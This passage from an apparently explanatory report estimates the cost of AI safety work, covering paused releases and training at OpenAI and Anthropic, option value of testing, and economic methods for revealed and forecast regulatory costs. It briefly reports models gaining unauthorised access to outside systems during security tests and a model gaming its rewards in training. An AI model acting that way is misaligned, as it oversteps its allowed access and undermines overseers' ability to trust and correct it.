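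OpenAI told Condon's news agency that it expects to "hit pause" again. A developer that expects pauses can keep a list of useful jobs that don't involve the restricted model, so the next pause may cost less per day.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for a better Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1. Under the formula, the cost of this delay is $233 million to $644 million. This assumes that GPT-6.2 would have come out on the same day if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1. If repairing GPT-6.1's faults also delayed GPT-6.2, the cost is higher.

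OpenAI's actual sales don't show whether the estimate is right. NDTV Profit reports that annualised revenue at the end of November was almost 20% below an internal target of around $62 billion. That gap of $12 billion a year, or about $33 million a day, could easily include the whole estimated cost of the shelved release. But the reports mostly attribute it to the cool reception of GPT-6.2. If customers didn't want to pay much more for GPT-6.2, they might not have paid much more for GPT-6.1 either, in which case the 10% is too high. If they had only postponed their purchases, some of the money should have started to arrive after 17 November, though two weeks is a short time to see it.

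Users waited for a better and cheaper model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price per unit of text by 20%. The price cut by itself transfers money from OpenAI to its customers, but doing the same job with less computing is a real saving, and any delay postpones it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this improvement GPT-6.1 would have delivered in October.

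### Anthropic's paused environments

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it then paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which its models train, for unreleased models. The pause lasted "several weeks". Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

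Anthropic gives no cost, exact dates or share of training affected, and doesn't say whether a model came out late. Zvi cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. On the earlier assumptions, each day a release is delayed would cost Anthropic about $18 million, but there may have been no delay. The formula is easier to apply to the six-week hold on new general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November, because the company stated its length. For that hold, the formula gives a cost of about $770 million if all the sales are lost.

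The same August post shows that Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers to security and related work was temporary. It began in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Three months of the engineers' time costs about $22 million, rather than $90 million for a full year. This estimate doesn't include the cost of delayed products, though product teams also stopped developing most new features during this time.

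### What waiting can teach

A delay lets a developer learn something before it takes a step it can't undo. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open in this way option value. The sums so far don't include it, because they count waiting as time in which nothing useful happens.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause $3 billion of harm after release, so the expected harm is $300 million. If the flaw exists, each week of testing has a 50% chance of finding it in time for the developer to fix it. The first week of testing prevents an expected $150 million of harm, the second $75 million and the third about $38 million. If each week of delay costs society $50 million, it is worth waiting two weeks but not three. The two weeks cost $100 million and prevent an expected $225 million of harm, so the net cost of the delay is minus $125 million.

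A developer that would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm would value the first week of testing at $15 million. If each week of delay cost it $50 million in profit, it would release the model immediately, although society would be better off if it waited.

Waiting has option value only if the developer uses the time for tests that could change its decision, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 did. Anthropic also found problems in more than 10% of its training environments when it stopped all changes to them for about a month in April. But in its assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic concedes that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so a longer wait with the same audits might have taught it nothing. The company has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, which should make time spent on testing more valuable.

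Waiting is also worth less when the developer can reverse the step. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it went back to an earlier saved version and discarded three days of training. Since the mistake set training back only a few days, a long pause would have been a poor way to prevent it. A developer can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own machines, but it can't undo harm the model has already done or recall a model that people have downloaded.

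The argument against delay is that $50 million a week leaves out most of what users lose. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, which helps both attackers and the people who repair it. While OpenAI withholds such a model, defenders find fewer flaws, and an attacker may find one first. If users and defenders lose benefits worth $15 million a day beyond what they would have paid, the weekly cost of delay rises from $50 million to $155 million. The first week of testing prevents only $150 million of expected harm, so even one week would be too long. At $5 million a day, the weekly cost would be $85 million and one week of testing would still be worthwhile.

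A developer can release a model while holding back some of its abilities. OpenAI released Astra in September but initially limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. Most customers could use most of the model, so OpenAI lost fewer sales than it would have by holding all of it back. The delay mainly affected defenders outside the group, who had to wait for the abilities they needed most.

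## Inferring the cost from an organisation's total output

The methods so far add up the separate costs of safety work, such as staff hours, compute, lost performance and days of delay. An estimator can instead compare what an organisation produces with what it could have produced from the same inputs without the safety work. This avoids having to identify which hours or machines served safety. Economists turned to this approach because they doubted the pollution-control costs that factories reported.

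### Why reported spending may be wrong

In 1973 the US Census Bureau began to ask manufacturers what they spent on pollution control. The amount a firm reports in such a survey is its stated cost. In *Estimating Pollution Abatement Costs*, Färe, Grosskopf and Pasurka (2003) explain why these answers became harder to trust. If a factory adds a filter to a chimney, its accountants can look up the price. If it redesigns the whole process to make less smoke, they have to estimate what an alternative process that was never built would have cost. Such redesigns grew from 17.4% of manufacturers' capital spending on air pollution control in 1973 to 48.3% in 1994. Firms may also have had reasons to exaggerate, and the surveys left out some costs, such as paperwork.

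AI developers do both kinds of safety work. A team whose only job is testing models for dangerous abilities is like the filter. Training a model to stay within its authority in the same run that teaches it to write code is more like the redesigned process.

Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1998), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, wrote out the question a survey would need to include to measure the true cost. A plant would report its direct outlays, then subtract any savings elsewhere and any gains from innovations prompted by environmental rules. It would add the value of lost flexibility, of other investments it gave up, of new equipment it didn't buy because the rules were stricter for new equipment, and of its managers' time. The Census Bureau asked for little more than the direct outlays, and Morgenstern and colleagues thought few firms could have answered the rest.

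The surveys miss some hidden costs, which appear in the accounts under another heading. If an engineer at an AI developer waits two days for permission to start a training job, the accounts record those days as product-team pay. The wait also reduces the team's output, so it should show up in production data. A revealed cost is the loss of output that an estimator infers from such data. It can include both hidden costs and hidden savings, but the estimator still has to work out what the organisation would have produced without the safety work.

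### Growth accounting

US labour productivity in private business grew by 3.3% a year from 1948 to 1965 but by only 1.2% a year from 1973 to 1978, according to Norsworthy, Harper and Kunze (1979), in *The Slowdown in Productivity Growth*. Federal regulation of pollution and workplace safety had expanded in the meantime, so economists asked how much of the slowdown it explained. They used growth accounting, which separates the growth that comes from using more inputs from the rest:

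productivity growth = output growth − sum of (each input's share of cost × its growth)

Suppose output grows by 5%. Labour makes up 70% of cost and grows by 2%, while equipment makes up the other 30% and grows by 4%. Inputs as a whole grow by 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6%, so productivity grows by 2.4%.

The economist Edward Denison applied this to regulation in an article for the January 1978 issue of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (1978). As Conrad and Morrison describe his method, he estimated how much the rules had added to the cost of production and converted this into a percentage reduction in output per unit of input. The reduction slows growth only while the burden is increasing:

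loss of productivity growth ≈ yearly rise in the share of inputs that goes to compliance

A developer that raises the safety share of its inputs from 6% to 9% in one year loses about 3 points of measured growth that year. Norsworthy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the national slowdown, arguing that a burden in the 1970s can explain the slowdown only if the burden was growing faster than before.

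Denison's estimates were small. Gray (1984), in *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity*, reports that in 1979 Denison attributed 0.35 percentage points of the 1972–75 slowdown to regulation, and that he later put the figure for 1973–81 at 0.15. *Government controls and productivity* estimates that environmental rules introduced since 1967 had lowered output per unit of input by 1.18% by 1978, or about 0.11 percentage points a year. It adds that the yearly burden did not taper off as it usually does after a new rule, because the standards kept getting stricter. The burden may also fail to taper off for AI developers that tighten their safeguards with each model.

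Because Denison started from estimates of compliance costs, any error in those carried over into his results. Gray tried to measure the effect directly, by comparing 450 manufacturing industries to see whether the more heavily regulated ones had slowed down more. Average productivity growth in these industries was 1.46 points a year lower in 1973–78 than in 1959–69. Gray estimated how much of the drop went with workplace safety inspections and how much with the running costs of pollution control:

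0.26 points (inspections) + 0.31 points (pollution control) = 0.57 points a year

That is 39% of the slowdown, whereas Gray's reading of earlier studies was that regulation explained about 10%.

A comparison of industries can pick up indirect effects that compliance costs leave out, such as disruption and uncertainty about future rules. It can also pick up anything else that heavily regulated industries had in common, such as high energy use at a time when energy prices were rising sharply, as they did in 1973. Gray notes that in an earlier study by Robert Crandall, the link between pollution equipment and productivity disappeared once Crandall took energy use into account. In Gray's own data the link remained, and regulation still explained 35–36% of the slowdown. But his two measures of regulation accounted for only about 4% of the variation in slowdown among industries. He also found signs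 that part of the loss came from a one-time adjustment, in which case growth would later recover.

Growth accounting also counts pollution equipment as an input but not cleaner air as an output. Conrad and Morrison's formula for the resulting bias is:

understatement of growth = abatement equipment's share of cost × (its growth − output growth)

If the equipment makes up 2% of cost and grows by 10% a year while output grows by 2%, the usual measure understates productivity growth by 0.02 × (10 − 2) = 0.16 percentage points a year. For manufacturing in 1973–80, the correction raised average annual productivity growth from 1.57% to 1.79% in the United States, from 2.86% to 2.97% in Germany, and from 0.23% to 0.28% in Canada.

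Even the US correction explains only about 13% of the slowdown. Between 1967–73 and 1973–80, US growth fell by 1.10 percentage points on the usual measure and by 0.96 points on the corrected one. The bias could be larger for an AI developer. If safety compute made up 6% of its costs and doubled in a year in which output grew by half, the understatement would be roughly 0.06 × (100 − 50) = 3 percentage points.

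### What studies of individual plants found

Industry averages hide large differences between plants, so economists moved on to data from individual factories. They asked how much a plant's total cost rises when its reported spending on pollution control rises by one dollar. An increase of $1 means the reported cost is right, a larger increase suggests hidden costs, and a smaller one suggests hidden savings.

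Gray and Shadbegian's *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation, and Plant-Level Productivity* (1995) covers paper mills, oil refineries and steel mills from 1979 to 1990. For *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation* (2002), Joshi, Krishnan and Lave studied 55 steel mills and then interviewed company managers and plant accountants. Morgenstern and colleagues used census data on eleven industries and put most weight on the four that spent most on pollution control.

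| Study | Comparison | Rise in total cost per reported dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Shadbegian | Between plants | Paper $1.74, oil $1.35, steel $3.28 |
| Gray and Shadbegian | Within plants over time | Smaller and not statistically significant |
| Joshi and colleagues | 55 steel mills | $10–11, of which $9–10 is hidden |
| Morgenstern and colleagues | Between plants | Paper $0.92, plastics $0.87, oil $2.56, steel $2.98 |
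| Morgenstern and colleagues | Within plants over time | Paper $0.38, plastics $1.38, oil $1.59, steel $0.93 |

Morgenstern and colleagues prefer the comparison within plants, which gives an average of $0.73 across the four industries. That is not significantly different from $1, so they found no evidence that firms understate their costs. Only the figure for paper mills differed significantly from $1, and those mills appear to have overstated their costs. In the 2001 version, Morgenstern and colleagues add that some plants may save money while others bear costs that nobody counts.

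The error could plausibly go in either direction. Pollution equipment may crowd out other investments, and stricter rules for new plants may keep old, inefficient ones running. But a plant may also recover and reuse materials it once discarded, and if it has to stop a production line to install a filter, it can make other improvements while the line is down. Similarly, an AI developer that pauses training can carry out maintenance that would otherwise have required a separate pause.

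### Why the plant studies disagree

The main reason is that comparing different plants measures something different from tracking one plant over time. Suppose an old steel mill reports spending $4 million on pollution control and has total costs of $130 million. A new mill with the same output reports $1 million and has total costs of $100 million. The old mill reports $3 million more in pollution spending and has $30 million more in total costs, or $10 for each extra reported dollar. Now suppose the old mill spends another $1 million on filters and its total costs rise to $131 million. Here, each extra reported dollar adds only one dollar to total costs. The old mill's age raised both its pollution spending and its other costs, so comparing the two mills makes the effect of age look like a hidden cost of regulation.

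Morgenstern and colleagues think that age, location and the quality of management distort the comparisons between plants in this way. Their data support this, since their estimate for steel falls from $2.98 to $0.93 when they compare each plant with itself. Gray and Shadbegian found the same pattern. The researchers therefore disagree more about which comparison to trust than about the facts.

The argument for comparing different plants, rather than the same plant over time, is that reported spending contains errors. A plant's true spending may hardly change from one year to the next, so much of the change in its reports could be noise, which hides any real relationship. Morgenstern and colleagues reply that noise would pull their estimate of the hidden cost towards zero, whereas they found savings for paper mills. But errors can also create apparent savings, because the census doesn't separate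 inputs for pollution control from inputs for production, and production cost has to be calculated as total cost minus reported spending. If a plant overstates its spending by $1 million, its production cost appears $1 million too low. Some of the savings at paper mills may come from such errors.

The figure of $10–11 for steel mills probably has a further problem. Morgenstern and colleagues examined an earlier study of steel by Joshi, Lave and others, which put the cost at $7 to $12 per dollar. It found that a 1% rise in regulatory costs went with a 0.3% rise in total cost, and converted this percentage into dollars:

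rise in total cost per dollar = 0.3 × total cost ÷ reported regulatory cost

If a mill reports that regulation is 3% of its costs, the formula estimates a cost of $10 per reported dollar. The estimate rises to $30 if the mill reports 1%, and to $300 if it reports 0.1%. Morgenstern and colleagues found that the ratio of production cost to regulatory cost can vary by a factor of 10,000 within an industry, and considered such differences in cost per dollar implausible. The interviews that Joshi and colleagues held with accountants are useful for finding where hidden costs are, but they don't confirm the multiplier.

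Comparisons within plants are the better model for an AI developer that wants to know what another dollar of safety spending will cost, but they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for oil refineries runs from $0.43 to $2.75 per reported dollar. Results for the seven industries that spend less on pollution control were more extreme. Even the comparison within plants gave more than $20 per reported dollar for car factories, and Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that their model doesn't fit these industries. It may also work poorly for AI, where safety is also a small share of spending and products differ a great deal.

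A multiplier taken from steel can also give implausible results. At $10 per dollar, the middle estimate of Anthropic's safety spending in 2025, $536 million, would become $5.4 billion, more than half of the company's expenses that year. In any case, these multipliers describe one additional dollar, so they shouldn't be applied to a whole budget.

### The frontier method

Färe and colleagues start from physical output instead of reported spending. They treat a power plant as producing both electricity and pollution, and compare how much electricity it could make from the same inputs with and without a limit on pollution. The result depends on what it takes to get rid of the pollution.

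Free disposability means that a producer can get rid of harm at no cost, like a factory that may emit as much smoke as it likes. Weak disposability means that a producer may have to give up output to reduce harm. A plant that makes 100 units of electricity and 6 of smoke can halve both, to 50 and 3, but may be unable to make 100 units of electricity with only 3 of smoke. Each assumption produces its own frontier, and the cost of safety is the gap between them:

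cost of safety = price × (most output if harm doesn't matter − most output at the present level of harm)

Take three AI developers with the same staff and compute. In a year, A produces 60 units of product and 2 of harm, B produces 100 and 6, and C produces 70 and 4. To find out what C could have produced, the method looks for the best mixture of the three:

output of the mixture = 60a + 100b + 70c, where a + b + c = 1

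Here a, b and c are the weights on each developer's way of working. If C has to keep harm at 4, the mixture must satisfy 2a + 6b + 4c = 4. The best choice is half A and half B, which gives 80 units of product. If harm doesn't matter, the mixture only has to produce at least 4 units of it, so C can copy B and produce 100.

| Developer | Product | Harm | Most product at that level of harm | Most product if harm doesn't matter | Lost to inefficiency | Lost to safety |
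|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 4 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 20 |

C produces 30 units less than B. The method attributes 20 of them to safety and 10 to inefficiency, because a mixture of A and B makes 80 units without doing more harm than C. At $1 million per unit, C's safety cost is $20 million.

This split relies on Färe and colleagues' assumption that inefficiency is unrelated to pollution control, and the equivalent assumption may be wrong for an AI developer. Suppose C falls 10 units short partly or wholly because its engineers wait for safety reviews, which A and B organise better. If reviews cause the whole shortfall, safety costs C 30 units, and if they cause half of it, 25. But if C could run reviews the way A and B do, the extra 5 or 10 units are the cost of organising safety work badly. Whether they belong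 in the estimate depends on whether the estimator treats better organisation as feasible.

The zero for B is also misleading. B may do a lot of safety work, but no developer in the sample does less, so the data can't show what B gives up. Suppose a fourth developer with the same inputs does no safety work and produces 110 units of product and 12 of harm. Each estimated cost then rises by 10 units, to 50 for A, 10 for B and 30 for C, although none of the three has changed anything. If B were instead removed from the original sample, there would be no evidence that C could produce more than 70, and C's estimated cost would fall from 20 to zero.

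### Stated and revealed costs at 111 power plants

Färe and colleagues applied the method to 111 US power plants that burned mainly coal. The inputs were equipment, workers and fuel, and the harmful outputs were sulphur dioxide and fine particles. For each plant, they compared the revealed cost with the cost its owner had reported in a Department of Energy survey. The survey left out the extra cost of cleaner fuel, so they excluded it too by comparing each plant only with mixtures of plants that burned fuel of the same quality.

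| Year | Revealed cost | Stated cost of collecting pollutants | Stated cost of collection and disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $125 million | $162 million | $251 million |
| 1995 | $273 million | $223 million | $314 million |

The 1995 totals are fairly close, but the two methods can give very different figures for individual plants. The revealed cost was zero at 85 of the 111 plants, and ten plants accounted for about 83% of the total. The revealed cost was $51.7 million at the Powerton plant, where the stated cost was $3.5 million, and zero at Martin Lake, where the stated cost was $32.1 million. Across all the plants, Färe and colleagues found no significant correlation between revealed cost and the stated cost of collection and disposal.

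Some of the gap comes from the survey, which excluded the electricity that pollution-control equipment uses. That electricity amounted to about 2% of net output at the 19 plants with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Färe and colleagues also had to treat unanswered survey questions as zeros.

The method causes the rest of the gap, partly because of how it treats B's case. If a plant has a scrubber but still makes more electricity from its inputs than any other plant, its revealed cost is zero. The 19 plants with scrubbers reported 60% of all stated costs, but the method assigned them only 7% of the revealed costs. Every plant in the sample had also been subject to pollution rules for years, so the "unregulated" frontier shows only the least regulated plants of 1995, which makes revealed costs too low. Other errors raise them. For example, if a badly run plant happens to emit little,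 the method can attribute part of its lost output to pollution control.

Revealed costs also more than doubled in a year, while the stated cost of collection and disposal rose by a quarter. Average sulphur dioxide emissions per plant fell by about a quarter, so stricter control may explain some of the increase. But the number of plants with revealed costs above $10 million rose from three to ten, and without those plants the totals would have been $36 million and $47 million. An estimator should therefore check how much the result changes after removing the few most influential producers. Färe and colleagues still consider the method useful alongside surveys, especially where firms have built pollution control into the production process.

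### Valuing unpriced output at its cost

Growth accounting counts the output of safety work as zero. National accountants have a similar problem with services that nobody sells, and often value them at the cost of providing them. If tests are valued at cost, the developer that moves 12 of its 100 units of compute from product work to tests has an output of 88 units of product plus 12 of tests, or 100 in total. Its productivity is then 1 instead of 0.88.

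The convention keeps safety work from looking like waste by assumption, so total output doesn't show whether the work was done efficiently. If the developer ran the same tests carelessly and used 20 units, it would have 80 units of product and 20 of tests, and its output would still be 100. If its engineers then found a way to run them with 6 units, the total would be 94 + 6 = 100 again.

Norsworthy and colleagues excluded non-profit institutions and household workers from their study because the national accounts measured the output of both by inflation-adjusted pay, so their recorded productivity growth had to be zero. The accounts also measured the output of banks by the labour they used, which left out any improvement in service that computers brought.

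Conrad and Morrison's correction relies on a related assumption. In their model, a firm buys just enough pollution-control equipment to meet the legal standard, and preventing the last unit of pollution is worth what it costs. They interpret this cost as the value society implicitly placed on cleaner air when it set the standard. It overstates the true value if the standard was too strict and understates it if the standard was too lax. When an AI developer chooses its own standard, its spending to meet that standard shows only how much the developer was willing to pay.

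### The data an AI estimate would need

Färe and colleagues could do their study because US power plants' inputs, electricity output and emissions are, unusually, all public. To repeat it for AI, an outsider would need four things from each developer: the amount of useful work its models do, the staff and compute it uses, the price of its product, and the harm its models cause. Revenue is a poor substitute for the amount of work. When OpenAI cut its prices by 20% with GPT-6.2, the same work brought in less money, so output measured by revenue would have appeared to fall. Data on inputs are also incomplete. Anthropic, for example, doesn't disclose how it divides its compute between research and customers.

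Harm is the hardest to measure. If C's monitors record 4 units of harm but miss one unit in five, its true harm is 5. At that level the best mixture produces 90 units of product, so C's safety cost is 10 rather than 20, and its inefficiency is 20 rather than 10. A developer with better monitors will also record more harm than a careless one. Much AI safety work aims to prevent disasters so rare that every developer may record none for years. If A, B and C all recorded zero harm, the method would attribute A's shortfall of 40 units and C's shortfall of 30 to inefficiency and estimate the cost of safety as zero.

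The estimator would therefore need a measure of risk that varies even in years without accidents. One candidate is how often each model exceeds its authority in a standard test, like the one OpenAI built after the attack on Hugging Face. All developers would have to run the same test under the same conditions, and none could train their models on it.

There are also too few leading developers to estimate a reliable frontier, and their technology changes too fast to combine many years of data. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute grew about fivefold in 15 months, which would hide the effect of a safety measure that uses a few percent of compute. An analyst inside a company could instead compare teams or training projects, using a log of compute jobs like the one Dean and Larsen propose.

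Morgenstern and colleagues write that they would ideally have imposed stricter rules on a random group of plants and compared it with the rest. Economists who study factories can't run that experiment, but a developer can with many of its own rules. Suppose it introduces new safety reviews in half of its product teams, chosen at random, and those teams complete 5% less work over the next quarter than the others. If they report spending 3% of their time on reviews, each reported hour reduced the teams' output by about 1.7 hours of work.

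The experiment has to be large. If output typically varies by 15% from one team to another, the chance error in a comparison of 20 teams with 20 others is about 15 × √(2/20) = 4.7 percentage points, almost as large as the loss the experiment is meant to measure. With 200 teams in each group, the error falls to 1.5 points. Few developers have that many comparable teams, but those with fewer can reduce the error by measuring each team before and after the change. A decision that affects the whole company at once, such as holding back a model, leaves no unaffected teams for comparison.

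## Checking cost forecasts against what was later paid

Regulators have to decide on a rule before anyone has paid to comply with it, so they rely on a forecast of the cost, called an ex ante estimate. An ex post estimate, made after the rule takes effect, helps to show how accurate the forecast was. Economists have compared the two for several dozen rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. Their results suggest how far to trust forecasts of the cost of AI safety work.

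Even a cost estimate made after a rule takes effect is partly hypothetical, because researchers can observe only what firms did under the rule and must estimate what they would have done without it. An error in that baseline can make an accurate forecast look wrong.

### Twenty-five rules

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared regulators' cost forecasts for 25 rules with later studies of the same rules. Most of the rules came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). A forecast generally counted as accurate if the actual figure was within 25% of it.

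| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Harrington and colleagues report 12 overestimates and 6 underestimates of total cost in their summary, but the six underestimates in their table are of cost per unit. Total cost exceeded the forecast for only two rules, both small.

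The three rows can give different results for the same rule. In an example from Harrington and colleagues, a regulator expects 100 plants to cut their emissions from 100 units to 25 at $200,000 each. That is $20 million for 7,500 units, or about $2,670 per unit. There turn out to be 200 plants, each emitting only 50 units and paying $100,000 to get down to 25. The total is still $20 million, but it removes only 5,000 units, at $4,000 per unit. The forecast was too high per plant, too low per unit and right in total.

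Forecasters often got the baseline wrong. OSHA's forecast for its 1972 asbestos rule assumed more exposure than workers had, so firms had less to fix than it predicted. The EPA's forecast for the 1990 sulphur dioxide limits left out about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, partly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper.

Incomplete compliance also makes a rule look cheap. Steel firms spent far less than OSHA had forecast on its 1976 rule for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for blast furnaces, mainly because they did not fully comply. As a result, their workers got less protection, and each unit of protection cost more than OSHA had expected. In 4 of the 12 cases where total cost was below the forecast, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed.

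Some savings were real, because firms found cheaper methods. Forecasters had assumed that older boilers could burn a mix containing at most 5% low-sulphur coal, but experiments at some power plants showed that 40% would work. Scrubbers removed about 95% of the sulphur instead of the expected 80–85%. Innovation is probably one reason agencies overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules that used market incentives, such as tradable permits. These rules let firms choose how to comply, which makes it harder to predict what firms will do.

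Harrington and colleagues also attribute overestimates to the way agencies work. Many laws require an agency to name a technology that could meet the standard, and the agency bases its forecast on the price of that technology. Firms will use it only if they can't find anything cheaper, so the forecast is a maximum. Firms that supply cost data often quote off-the-shelf equipment, since it isn't worth designing something better before the rule is final. Agencies may also soften a rule at the last minute without updating the forecast. If a forecast is far too low, the industry complains and the agency corrects it, but nobody has the same reason to complain about one that is far too high.

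These explanations are plausible, but the sample is too small to show how much each contributed. It also contains far more market-based rules than regulators usually write, which makes overestimates more common in the results. Among EPA and OSHA rules alone, the forecast cost per unit was too high for six and too low for six.

### Vinyl chloride

The forecast cost of meeting OSHA's 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, is a well-known overestimate. Goodstein and Hodges described it in The American Prospect in 1997. OSHA's consultant estimated that plants making the gas would pay $22 million a year to meet a limit of 2 to 5 parts per million, and that plants making the plastic would pay $87 million a year to meet a limit of 10 to 15. The consultant thought nobody could meet a limit of 1 part per million, and the president of Firestone's plastics division warned of "economic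 disaster".

OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million anyway. Researchers at the Wharton School later put the cost for both groups of plants at about $20 million a year, or 18% of the $109 million forecast for the much looser limits. Harrington and colleagues, who rely on a 1995 review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, similarly report that direct costs were 20–25% of the forecast. PVC prices rose by about 6%, but the forecast was still too high after the reviewers allowed for this.

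The main reason was a process called stripping, which reached the market within a year of the rule. It greatly reduced workers' exposure and improved production. The consultant had understandably not counted it as feasible, since nobody was selling it yet. But calling the limit impossible was a much stronger claim than saying that no known equipment could meet it.

Goodstein and Hodges report that actual costs were lower than forecast in all twelve cases of emission control they could find. Harrington and colleagues object that some of those forecasts came from industry, which has a reason to exaggerate, and that others were compared with a later forecast instead of actual costs. The twelve also include the coke ovens, where much of the apparent saving came from firms that didn't comply.

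### Later comparisons and a costly fuel rule

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) brought together nine new case studies with 34 comparisons of forecasts and outcomes. Only 12 of these concern costs, and the forecast was too high in 10 of them and too low in the other 2. The other 22 concern benefits or effectiveness, where 10 forecasts were too high, 6 too low and 6 accurate.

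Nine of the ten overestimates come from just two studies, so ten out of twelve is weaker evidence of overestimation than it looks. One study covers efficiency standards for five household appliances, and the other a single loan programme for sewage works in four states. The appliance study also credits the standards with every unforeseen improvement in technology, including any that would have happened without them. It may have missed some costs to consumers too, since owners of front-loading washing machines later won compensation for mould. Morgenstern finds only a slight tendency to overestimate and warns against drawing statistical conclusions.

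One of the two underestimates, for the Renewable Fuel Standard, was large. The rule, which the EPA expanded in 2010, requires set amounts of biofuel in the US fuel supply. Companies can comply by buying credits, so the price of a credit is a rough upper limit on what the rule adds to the price of fuel. In 2013, credit prices reached as much as 15 times the EPA's cost estimates. Speculation probably explains part of that peak, but Morgenstern reports that average credit prices were also well above the forecast. Prices fell after the EPA announced that it would reduce the required amounts.

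Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, give three reasons why the EPA's estimate was wrong. The EPA had used a single forecast of fuel prices, in which a gallon of petrol would cost almost twice as much as a gallon of ethanol by 2022, so replacing petrol with ethanol looked like a saving. The two prices stayed close. The EPA had also counted on large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, which producers never managed to make on a commercial scale. And it had not analysed the limits on how much ethanol could go into ordinary petrol.

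The vinyl chloride forecast was too high because it left out a technology that became available within a year. Applying a standard discount for innovation to every forecast would have reduced that error, but it would have made the biofuel forecast worse. That forecast was already too low because it included a technology that never became available on the expected scale.

Forecasts can also be too low because a programme grows. In 1972 the EPA estimated that towns needed $12.6 billion for better sewage treatment, but according to The American Prospect, spending on sewage treatment over the next nine years exceeded $160 billion. The two figures may not cover the same work. Still, Goodstein and Hodges think forecasters tend to overestimate the cost of preventing pollution and underestimate the cost of cleaning it up.

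Choosing the option with the lowest estimate has a similar effect, even if every estimate is honest. Suppose two monitoring systems would each cost a developer $100 million, and the estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. At least one estimate will be $80 million three times out of four, so the lower estimate will average 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = $90 million. If the developer picks the system with the lower estimate and budgets that amount, it will overrun its budget by $10 million on average.

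Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules to find out why forecasts and outcomes differed. Under 10 of the rules, firms complied differently than the EPA had expected. The baseline was wrong for eight, and the forecast did not properly account for innovation in six. For example, the EPA expected most car factories to meet a rule on paint fumes by installing expensive equipment to treat exhaust air. Car makers mostly changed their paint instead, and companies with several factories dealt with the paint supplier once for all of them.

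But Fraas and colleagues could use the studies to judge the forecast of total cost for only three rules. The forecast was probably too high for two, and relatively accurate for the early years of the third. Fraas and colleagues reach no general conclusion about whether the EPA's forecasts are too high or too low. We can know that a forecaster misjudged how firms would comply without knowing whether the cost forecast was too high or too low.

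### Why a high average ratio doesn't prove bias

Reviewers often divide each forecast by the actual cost and average the results. An average above one seems to prove that regulators exaggerate. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, a working paper published by the EPA, showed that it doesn't. Suppose the forecast is 100 and the actual cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The forecast is right on average, yet:

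average ratio of forecast to actual cost = ½ × 100/50 + ½ × 100/150 = 1.33

Suppose regulators forecast a cost of 100 for each of many rules, and each rule's actual cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. The forecasts are right on average, but an analyst who divided forecast by actual cost and averaged the ratios would conclude that regulators overestimate costs by a third. The ratio is 2 when the actual cost is 50 and 0.67 when it is 150, which averages to about 1.33. Dividing actual cost by forecast avoids this, because ½ × 50/100 + ½ × 150/100 = 1.

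Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. Suppose a rule will cost each developer either $1 million or $3 million and will apply to either 10 developers or 30, with all four combinations equally likely. The total will be $10 million, $30 million, $30 million or $90 million, which averages $40 million. A regulator who forecasts $40 million is right on average but too high three times out of four, because the $90 million outcome pulls the average up. Simpson argues that regulatory costs are often skewed this way, partly because they come from multiplying uncertain numbers.

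Simpson proposed a different test, which fits a straight line relating actual costs to forecasts:

actual cost = α + β × forecast + error

If forecasts are unbiased, α should be 0 and β should be 1. In the 18 cases with usable figures, α was −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and β was 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Neither differs significantly from the value expected of unbiased forecasts, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

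The journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns against treating this result as strong evidence that the forecasts were unbiased. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the data are also consistent with forecasts that are moderately too high. The 18 cases are only those with good records, and agencies may have forecast costs in these cases more carefully than usual.

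The size of the errors is clearer than their direction. In Simpson's sample, the ratio of forecast to actual cost ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, so a forecast of $100 million could precede an actual cost of anything from $9 million to $483 million.

### Forecasts for AI rules

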